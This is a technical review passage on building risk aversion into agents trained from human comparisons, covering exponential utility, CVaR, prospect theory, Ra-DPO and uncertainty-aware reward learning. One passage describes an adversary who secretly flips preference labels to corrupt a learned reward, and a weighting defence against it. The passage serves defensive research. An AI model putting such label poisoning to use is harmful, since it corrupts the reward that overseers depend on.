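Adding x to every payoff multiplies the difference in utility by e^(−0.2x) for the more cautious judge and by e^(−0.1x) for the other, so the cautious judge's preference weakens faster. Tripling that judge's precision only delays the reversal. The same reversal happens under constant relative risk aversion when the stakes are multiplied, sometimes by a modest amount. In one of Sung and Wincelberg's examples, tripling stakes of a few dollars reverses the order of two people whose risk-aversion coefficients are 0.8 and 0.3.

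With noise on certainty equivalents and λ = 1, the judge with a = 0.2 picks the sure option 90% of the time and the judge with a = 0.1 picks it 77%, whatever amount we add. But Sung and Wincelberg prove that using certainty equivalents doesn't remove every reversal. With X and Y, for example, the judge with a = 1 picks the safer gamble 50.1% of the time, less often than the judge with a = 0.15, who picks it 59%.

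The three papers disagree partly because they test different pairs:

| Pair | Apesteguia and Ballester | Keffert and Schweizer | Sung and Wincelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $5 or the $60 gamble | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count, because the averages differ |
| Y or X | Counts | Doesn't count, because the preference for Y weakens at high a | Counts |

The two sets of reversals also depend on different assumptions about noise. Apesteguia and Ballester's appear in comparisons between people with the same noise, while Sung and Wincelberg's occur with any noise that meets their condition.

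The condition that similar pairs have similar noise matters. Suppose each person picks the option they prefer with a fixed probability, however slight the preference. The noise then changes abruptly where the preference switches from one option to the other, which breaks the condition, and no reversals occur if the more cautious person also makes fewer mistakes.

Sung and Wincelberg cite an experiment by Bruner in which more risk-averse people picked the riskier of two such gambles less often, which suggests that real people don't show these reversals systematically. They set aside the random parameter model because it predicts that all risk-averse people pick Y every time, so their choice frequencies would not differ.

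One recommended alternative is to change the utility function, for example to a weighted average of two exponential utilities, one with high risk aversion and one with low. Researchers fix both utilities in advance and estimate only the weight on the more risk-averse one. Suppose this weight is 0.5 for one person and 0.2 for another, and their noise has the same shape. The first person then always picks the safer gamble more often if their precision is at least (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.5), or 1.6, times the second's. A much noisier first person could still pick it less often, but the form of the utility function no longer makes such reversals unavoidable. A similar average of two power functions also works.

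Another option is a family of functions such as log(c + x), where a smaller c means more risk aversion. When x is positive, the second derivative for a person with a larger c divided by that for a person with a smaller c never exceeds 1.

These alternatives give up the constant risk aversion that makes exponential utility convenient. Under a weighted average of two exponentials, for example, people become less cautious as outcomes improve. That may describe people better, but the theorem concerns only whether the predictions are consistent, so it doesn't establish how well they fit. Exponential utility with noise on certainty equivalents is adequate for a developer who estimates a single value of a from choices between gambles and sure outcomes. Someone who wants to rank many judges by caution, over gambles of every kind, has more reason to use one of the alternatives.

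### Learning the reward and the attitude together

So far the payoffs have been known sums of money. In reward learning, both the reward and the attitude to risk are unknown, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 90% chance of gaining a driver 1 unit and a 10% chance of causing a crash, and the driver is indifferent between it and staying put, which is worth 0. This preference fits both a risk-neutral driver who values a crash at −9 and a risk-averse driver with a = 1 who values it at about −1.9.

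Changing the odds can separate these explanations. With a 50% chance of a crash, the manoeuvre is worth −4 to the risk-neutral driver but only about −1.3 to the cautious one, so the risk-neutral driver would take a sure loss of 2 over the manoeuvre and the cautious driver would not.

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, present a method for learning a person's costs and attitude to risk from their choices. In each question, the researcher sets the probabilities of the outcomes that follow each action, and the person picks an action. They prove that enough random questions will identify both the costs and the attitude to risk, provided that the true combination is on a finite list of candidates. In simulations, questions designed to tell the candidates apart identified the right one much faster than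 random questions did. They haven't tested the method on people.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) used human participants in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. Inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations instead of comparisons, normally assumes that people minimise their average cost. Singh and colleagues instead assume that a person considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each plan by its highest average cost within that range. A narrow range around the true odds makes the person risk-neutral, while the widest possible range makes them consider only the worst case.

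Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases, belongs to this family of measures. Every measure in the family doubles when all the outcomes double. Exponential utility lacks this property, so it isn't in the family. Singh and colleagues avoid exponential utility partly because it turns a slight aversion to moderate losses into an extreme aversion to large ones.

Ten people used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on as before (30% chance), accelerated (30%), braked (30%) or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the possible moves but not the odds. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. Fitting it meant estimating the range of probabilities and the weights on costs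 such as distance and jerky acceleration. In the model, the chance that a driver chooses a manoeuvre falls exponentially with its risk-adjusted cost, as in Luce's rule.

Some participants stayed just behind the lead car, while others kept well back and often slowed down in advance. One very cautious driver kept an average distance of about six car lengths. For this driver, the risk-sensitive model predicted about 22% better on average than a model that minimised average cost, although the simpler model did clearly better at a few moments. The fitted probabilities were too high for braking and too low for acceleration.

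That 22% comes from one participant and has more than one possible explanation. Nobody told the participants the odds, so the cautious driver may have believed that the lead car braked more often than it did. Singh and colleagues' model is designed to cover both risk aversion and uncertainty about the odds, so it can predict such a driver's behavior without establishing which one caused it.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use value functions from prospect theory or an exponential function. They apply the function to the difference between what an agent receives and what it expected. With a prospect theory function, the same person can be cautious about gains and bold about losses. An exponential function can't represent this because its curve bends the same way everywhere. They tested the method on a small grid and on a model of ride-sharing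 passengers built from a company's prices and travel times. The researcher has to choose the form of the value function in advance.

### Prospect theory inside the Bradley-Terry model

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, return to pairwise comparisons. They keep the logistic formula but replace each option's average reward with its value under cumulative prospect theory. Each reward first passes through the curve that KTO adapts, which is steeper for losses than for gains. People also replace a probability p with a weight,

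w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^γ),

which exaggerates small chances when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 8%. When there are several gains or several losses, the weights depend on how the outcomes rank.

Suppose a robot's action has a 99% chance of earning a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of causing a collision worth −20. The average reward is 0.79, so judges who average rewards would pick the action over a sure 0 about 69% of the time. With the usual prospect-theory values and γ = 0.61 throughout, the action is worth −1.54 and judges would pick it only 18% of the time.

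A learner that assumes judges average rewards can fit that 18% only by assigning the collision a reward of about −253. That value leads to wrong predictions elsewhere. For example, the learner would predict that judges accept a sure loss of 10 to avoid a 10% chance of a collision, but these judges would choose the gamble.

Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. They ran each of the robot's seven possible actions 50 times to get its range of outcomes. The reward depended on five measurements, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and collisions. Artificial users compared pairs of actions, either by average reward or by prospect theory with moderate or strong distortions. One learner assumed that users compared actions by average reward, and the other estimated the reward weights and the prospect-theory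 values together.

Each learner did better when its assumption about how users weighed gambles was correct. The prospect-theory learner's extra flexibility made its choices worse when users averaged rewards. When users followed prospect theory, that learner's choices kept improving with more comparisons, while the other learner's choices remained worse.

The study had no human subjects, only artificial users who followed the same formulas that the learners assumed. It therefore measures how much worse a learner does when it assumes the wrong attitude to risk, but does not show whether people who compare a robot's actions follow prospect theory.

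## How can an agent trained from comparisons be made averse to risk?

Developers who know how much risk people accept still have to build that caution into the agent's objective. The objective uses a reward fitted to comparisons, which don't determine the reward's additive constant or scale. If adding 100 to every reward changes which gamble the agent prefers, its caution depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

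### Constants and scales

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of 4 and a coin flip that gives 0 or 10. The table shows what the flip is worth under four objectives, and how the choice changes if we add 100 to every reward or divide every reward by 10.

| Objective | Original rewards (sure option: 4) | Plus 100 (sure option: 104) | Divided by 10 (sure option: 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
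| Average reward | 5, takes the flip | 105, takes the flip | 0.5, takes the flip |
| Square-root utility | 2.5, takes the sure option | 104.9, takes the flip | 0.25, takes the sure option |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.2 | 2.83, takes the sure option | 102.83, takes the sure option | 0.475, takes the flip |
| CVaR, worst 80% of cases | 3.75, takes the sure option | 103.75, takes the sure option | 0.375, takes the sure option |

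Among expected-utility criteria, only linear and exponential utility always make the same choice after we add a constant. For a smooth, increasing utility u, the proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose adding c to every outcome never changes how u ranks gambles. Then u(x + c), as a function of x, ranks all gambles exactly as u(x) does.
2. Two utilities that rank all gambles alike can differ only in scale and starting point. So u(x + c) = k u(x) + m, where k and m may depend on c but not on x.
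3. Differentiating once gives u′(x + c) = k u′(x), and differentiating again gives u″(x + c) = k u″(x).
4. Dividing one by the other shows that −u″/u′ has the same value at x + c as at x. Since c can be anything, the ratio is a constant, a.
5. If u″ = −a u′, then u′ is proportional to e^(−a x). The utility is a straight line when a = 0 and an exponential otherwise.

Exponential utility still depends on the scale of the rewards. If we multiply every reward by s, an agent with risk aversion a ranks gambles the way an agent with risk aversion a × s ranked them before. These rankings agree for every s only if a is zero, so the average is the only expected-utility criterion that passes both tests.

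CVaR passes both tests without being an expected utility. Multiplying the rewards by s and adding c changes a CVaR of v to s × v + c, which leaves the order of gambles unchanged. The average minus a multiple of the standard deviation also passes, but it can rank a free lottery ticket below no ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of paying 10, and otherwise nothing, has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so with a multiple of 1 it scores below a sure 0.

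The scale of a fitted reward reflects how consistently people choose, so the same value of *a* makes an agent twice as risk-averse if its judges were twice as consistent. CVaR is the safer objective unless developers can estimate *a* from judges' choices between gambles. However, someone still has to choose the fraction α, and CVaR is still sensitive to distortions that change the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, such as careless answers that compress large gaps.

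### Risk across prompts

A language model's reward has a separate constant for each prompt, and neither CVaR nor exponential utility can handle these constants when the risk extends across prompts. Suppose half of a chatbot's requests are for poems and half are for tax advice. Policy P earns 1 on poems and 4 on tax advice, while Q earns 2 on both. Over the worst half of requests, P averages 1 and Q averages 2, so CVaR favors Q.

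Adding 10 to the reward of every poem changes no comparison between two answers to the same prompt, but it makes the tax questions the worst half of requests. P earns 4 on those and Q earns 2, so CVaR switches from favoring Q to favoring P. Exponential utility with a = 1 switches too. Average reward favors P both before and after, because the change adds 5 to both averages.

One solution is to measure risk within each prompt and then average the results, so that the constants add the same amount to every policy. This accounts for chance bad outcomes after an answer but gives no extra weight to the kinds of request the chatbot handles worst. Developers can also measure each reward relative to a reference answer to the same prompt, but they must then assume that the reference answers to all prompts are equally good.

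The problem disappears if there is only one constant. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) start every run of the agent in the same state and compare it with the same reference run. The reference run's unknown reward then shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount, so it cancels when one policy's CVaR is subtracted from another's.

### Exponential utility over several steps

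Howard and Matheson applied exponential utility to decisions over many steps in 1972. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the average value of the next state. With exponential utility, the equation multiplies instead, because e raised to a sum is a product. Let W(s) be the lowest average of e^(−a × future reward) that the agent can achieve from state s. For positive a, a lower W is better, and

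W(s) = lowest value, over all actions, of e^(−a × immediate reward) × E[W(next state)].

Consider a delivery van with a = 0.5. The side road earns 0 and always leads to a clear street. The main road earns 2 and leads to a clear street 90% of the time and to a traffic jam 10% of the time. A clear street earns 5. In a jam, the van can wait, which costs 4, or take a detour that costs 0 or 6 with equal chance. The calculation works backwards:

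1. On a clear street, W = e^(−2.5), or 0.082.
2. In a jam, waiting gives e^2, or 7.39, and the detour gives (1 + e^3)/2, or 10.54. The van waits, although the detour costs less on average.
3. At the start, the side road gives 0.082, and the main road gives e^(−1) × (0.9 × 0.082 + 0.1 × 7.39), or 0.299. The van takes the side road.

Converting W back into rewards with −(1/a) log W gives 5 for the side road and 2.41 for the main road. A risk-neutral van would take the main road, and the detour if necessary, and earn 6.2 on average. The van doesn't need to keep track of its past rewards, since they multiply every option's W by the same factor.

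Discounting can make the agent's choices inconsistent over time. A discount factor g multiplies a reward t steps away by g^t, so by the scaling rule an agent with risk aversion a evaluates that reward with a risk aversion of only a × g^t. For example, an agent with a = 0.2 and g = 0.9 might have to choose, ten steps from now, between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 0 or 10. When it plans ahead, its risk aversion for that choice is 0.07, which makes the flip worth 4.15, so it plans to take the flip. If it reconsiders when the time comes, its risk aversion is 0.2 and the flip is worth 2.83, so it takes the sure 4.

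Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, use a formula that Porteus introduced in 1975 to avoid such reversals:

value of a state = highest value, over all actions, of immediate reward + g × (entropic certainty equivalent of the next state's value).

The same a applies at every step, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. In one of their examples, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action with reward 1. The risky action has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every step from then on. With g = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for taking the safe one once and the risky one afterwards. With a = 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0. The bad state has a value of −100, so the exponential average multiplies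 its 1% probability by e^10, or about 22,000.

Thoppe and colleagues use the formula in two algorithms that learn from experience, without knowing the environment's probabilities. A single observation can't give an unbiased estimate of the certainty equivalent, because the certainty equivalent is the logarithm of an average. One algorithm therefore keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the average and takes its logarithm. The other learns the exponential average directly. They prove that both algorithms converge in problems small enough to list every state and action.

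Their solution generally doesn't equal the exponential utility of the total discounted reward, though they also state that it does. Their formula averages e^(−a R), where R is the reward still to come, and raises the result to the power g. Exponential utility averages e^(−a g R), which gives the same number only if R is certain. The two objectives produce different kinds of caution, and Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, note that either may be preferable, depending on the application.

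Bahrami and colleagues study how much data an agent needs to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset under an objective like Porteus's. The data needed grows exponentially with |a|/(1 − g), and they prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. With g = 0.9, raising a from 0.1 to 1 makes the main term in their bounds about 200 times larger. This is plausibly because small datasets miss the rare outcomes that dominate the exponential average.

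### Why the caution can't go into the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that adjusting the reward at each step, which would be simpler than changing the training algorithm, generally cannot make a risk-neutral agent behave cautiously. If two step-by-step reward functions put all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one function's totals are the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no step-by-step reward can have totals equal to the exponential utility of another reward's totals, unless that other reward is trivial.

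In a small example without discounting, an agent can earn 0 or 1 at each of two steps. Under exponential utility with a = 1, totals of 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0, 0.63 and 0.86, so a unit earned at the second step is worth 0.23 if the agent also earned one at the first step and 0.63 if it didn't. A reward that depends only on the current state and action has to be the same in both cases, so it can't match both values.

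The reward can distinguish the cases if the state includes the full history. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is possible in tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible history. They object that designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would lead to different behavior in another one. But a chatbot writing a single answer is always in a tree-shaped environment, because its state is the text so far, so developers can apply the exponential function to the final reward. For robots and other agents whose states don't record the past, the training algorithm has to produce the risk aversion.

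### CVaR from comparisons of whole runs

An agent that maximises CVaR over a whole run does need to remember its past rewards. The usual calculation relies on the formula

CVaR = highest value, over all targets b, of b − (1/α) × (average shortfall below b).

For the coin flip for 0 or 10 with α = 0.8, the best target is 10. The average shortfall from that target is 5, so the result is 10 − 5/0.8 = 3.75. An agent can therefore set a target, try to minimize the average shortfall, and track how much of the target remains.

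*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) adapts CVaR to rewards learned from comparisons of whole runs. Such comparisons don't determine how a run's reward divides among its steps, so the objective can depend only on the reward of the run as a whole. The paper covers both static CVaR, which is computed from the distribution of a run's total reward, and nested CVaR, which applies the formula again at every step to the values of the possible next states. Suppose a run consists of two flips of a fair coin, each with a reward of 0 or 10, and α = 0.5. Static CVaR is 5, because the worst half of the totals is equally split between 0 and 10. Nested CVaR is 0, because the worse half of each flip's outcomes is 0.

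The method, RA-PbRL, repeats three steps:

1. Find all the reward functions and transition probabilities that remain plausible given the data.
2. Discard any policy that couldn't be the best under any of them.
3. Run the two remaining policies whose values could differ most, and ask a judge which run was better.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average shortfall per run tends to zero. The bound for static CVaR is proportional to 1/α, so it is 20 times larger at α = 0.05 than for a risk-neutral agent. The bound for nested CVaR also depends on how often runs reach the least-visited states. The proofs assume that a run's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that an exact planner is available.

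RA-PbRL reportedly had smaller shortfalls in bad scenarios than a risk-neutral method and an earlier CVaR method in an artificial environment with four states and three actions. For a simulated running robot, the exact calculations had to be replaced with approximations, so the proof doesn't apply in that test. The robot's 10,000 preference labels came from its true score, not from people.

Ni and Lai add an adversary who can secretly flip up to C of the judges' labels. CVaR makes such attacks more damaging, because an error about one of the worst runs can count up to 1/α times as much as it would in an average. Their method gives less weight to comparisons that test poorly understood features of the reward, where one false label could do the most harm. It fixes the weight before seeing the label. When the environment's transition probabilities are known, the total shortfall over K runs is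 at most roughly

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + d × C/(κ × α),

where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the choice curve over the possible reward gaps. Reducing α from 1 to 0.05 makes the ordinary learning error about 4.5 times larger and the damage from false labels 20 times larger.

In tests with 6,000 runs, α = 0.2 and 20 flipped labels, the method's total shortfall was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 without the weighting. A method that ignored the possibility of attack sometimes did better than both. But once the adversary flipped 80 labels, the range of rewards that this method produced, which was supposed to contain the true reward, no longer did so in any trial. All the labels were artificial, and a developer would need to know a limit on C in advance to use the weighted method.

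If the agent also has to learn the environment's probabilities, a small error in the probability of a rare event can change its estimate of the CVaR much more than its estimate of the average. Suppose a run earns 0 with a small probability p and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is 1 − p/α as long as p is at most α. With α = 0.05, mistaking a 2% chance of failure for 1% raises the estimated CVaR from 0.6 to 0.8, but raises the estimated average only from 0.98 to 0.99.

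### A risk-aware version of DPO

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, bring CVaR and the entropic certainty equivalent into DPO. "Risk" here means that the trained model may drift too far from the reference policy. At each token, their method, Ra-DPO, looks at the logarithm of the reference policy's probability divided by the new policy's. It applies CVaR or the entropic formula to this quantity over the tokens the reference policy might write, and then adds up the results over the answer. An earlier method, TDPO, used the plain average, which is a KL divergence. The loss for one comparison is

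−log σ(u − δ),

where u is the difference that DPO uses and δ is β times the rejected answer's total minus the chosen answer's. One of the two versions of Ra-DPO multiplies δ by a further weight and treats the chosen answer's total as fixed during each training step.

Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tested them on general instructions. After a correction for length, the better version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, the better version of TDPO won 53.0%, and DPO won 44.7%. The paper inconsistently identifies the opponent as both a GPT-4 model and a Pythia chatbot with 12 billion parameters. The second is much more plausible, since the trained models had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Ra-DPO usually drifted less than TDPO while ordering at least as many pairs correctly.

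These results are about staying close to the reference policy, not about avoiding harm to users. The only randomness is in which token the model samples next, and the method doesn't model what might happen after someone follows the model's advice.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

The outcome of a gamble is random, but an agent may also be unsure how good an outcome is because judges made too few comparisons. More comparisons reduce this uncertainty but don't make the gamble less random. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues guards against uncertain rewards by scoring a policy by its lowest plausible value.

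A rougher way to do the same thing is to train an ensemble of reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, but use the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 6, 5 and −2, and all give another answer a 2. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2, but its lowest score is −2, so the second answer wins. However, each model's scores include an arbitrary added constant. If the third model's scores were all 10 higher, the lowest scores would be 5 and 2, and the first answer would win. Before taking the lowest score, developers therefore need to choose a reference answer, subtract each model's score for it from that model's other scores, and make the models' scales match.

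Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, object that nobody has properly explained why disagreement among such models should track uncertainty about human preferences. Their method, UA-PbRL, instead uses how often judges have compared each run. It defines a run's reward as its log-odds of beating an average run, which fixes the constant. It then adds imaginary results against an average opponent, much like the usual remedy for one-sided records. With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss added, a run that won its only comparison with an average opponent gets a reward of 0.69, while a run with 300 wins and 100 losses against such opponents gets 1.09.

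In the full method, one neural network outputs the number of imaginary results for each run, and this number is larger for runs that judges compared more often. Another network predicts a distribution of rewards for each step, and the agent maximises the CVaR of its total reward.

Xu and colleagues tested UA-PbRL in mazes and simulated robot tasks where a risky region offered a shortcut. Random disturbances in this region made runs more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. The region therefore combined both kinds of risk, and the agent's success in avoiding it doesn't show which kind it responded to. One variant kept the CVaR objective but gave every run the same imaginary results. It did worse than the full method in the worst 10% of episodes on both robot tasks, which suggests that accounting for uncertainty helped. Xu and colleagues generated the preferences for these tests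 from the true rewards and the number of risky steps, so the labels also discouraged entering the region.

The method also reduced harmful answers from two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4o on 280 test prompts. Harmful answers were rare in the training data, and Xu and colleagues argue that this made the rewards for such answers uncertain. By the same reasoning, the method would also penalize good answers of an unusual kind.

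### Seeking risk to explore

On tasks that a program can check, developers may want the opposite attitude. With a negative a, the exponential objective encourages a model to explore problems it hardly ever solves. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a problem with probability p. At a = −2, the certainty equivalent is

(1/2) × log(1 + p × (e^2 − 1)).

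| Chance of solving the problem | Benefit of a small increase in p, a = −2 | a near 0 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.00 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1 | 1.95 |

If training adds up the certainty equivalents of many problems, a risk-seeking objective gives progress on the hardest problem in the table more than six times as much weight as progress on the easiest. A risk-averse objective gives most weight to problems the model can nearly always solve. For any single problem, the best policy under every a is to solve it every time.

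Thoppe and colleagues mention that Jiang and colleagues used an exponential objective to train language models in 2025. Seeking risk is more dangerous with a fitted reward, because exponential weighting magnifies errors in the reward.

### What caution costs

Xu and colleagues' robot tasks give the clearest measure of how much average reward an agent loses by being cautious, because one variant of UA-PbRL used the same reward model but maximised the average instead of CVaR. All the rewards are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

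| Task | Objective | Average reward | Average over the worst 10% of episodes | Steps in the risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Average | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Ant | CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| Swimmer | Average | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| Swimmer | CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

On Ant, caution made the average 7% worse and the worst tenth of episodes 16% better. On Swimmer, the figures were 13% and 14%. The worst tenth on Ant gained 420 per episode, while the other nine tenths lost about 189 per episode on average. On Swimmer, the gain was 572 and the loss about 439. A developer would accept this trade-off only if the worst episodes mattered much more than the rest, as they might if they represented crashes.

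An agent can avoid risk without giving up average reward when the risky option is also worse on average. In one of the three mazes, UA-PbRL had the highest average reward of the five methods tested (70.3, compared with 64.2 for ordinary preference learning) and the best result in the worst 10% of episodes. In another maze, UA-PbRL averaged only 32.6, compared with 47.6 for a method that trains directly on preferences, although UA-PbRL again did better in the worst episodes. Each figure comes from only four training runs, and the results varied too much between runs for either difference in averages to be reliable.
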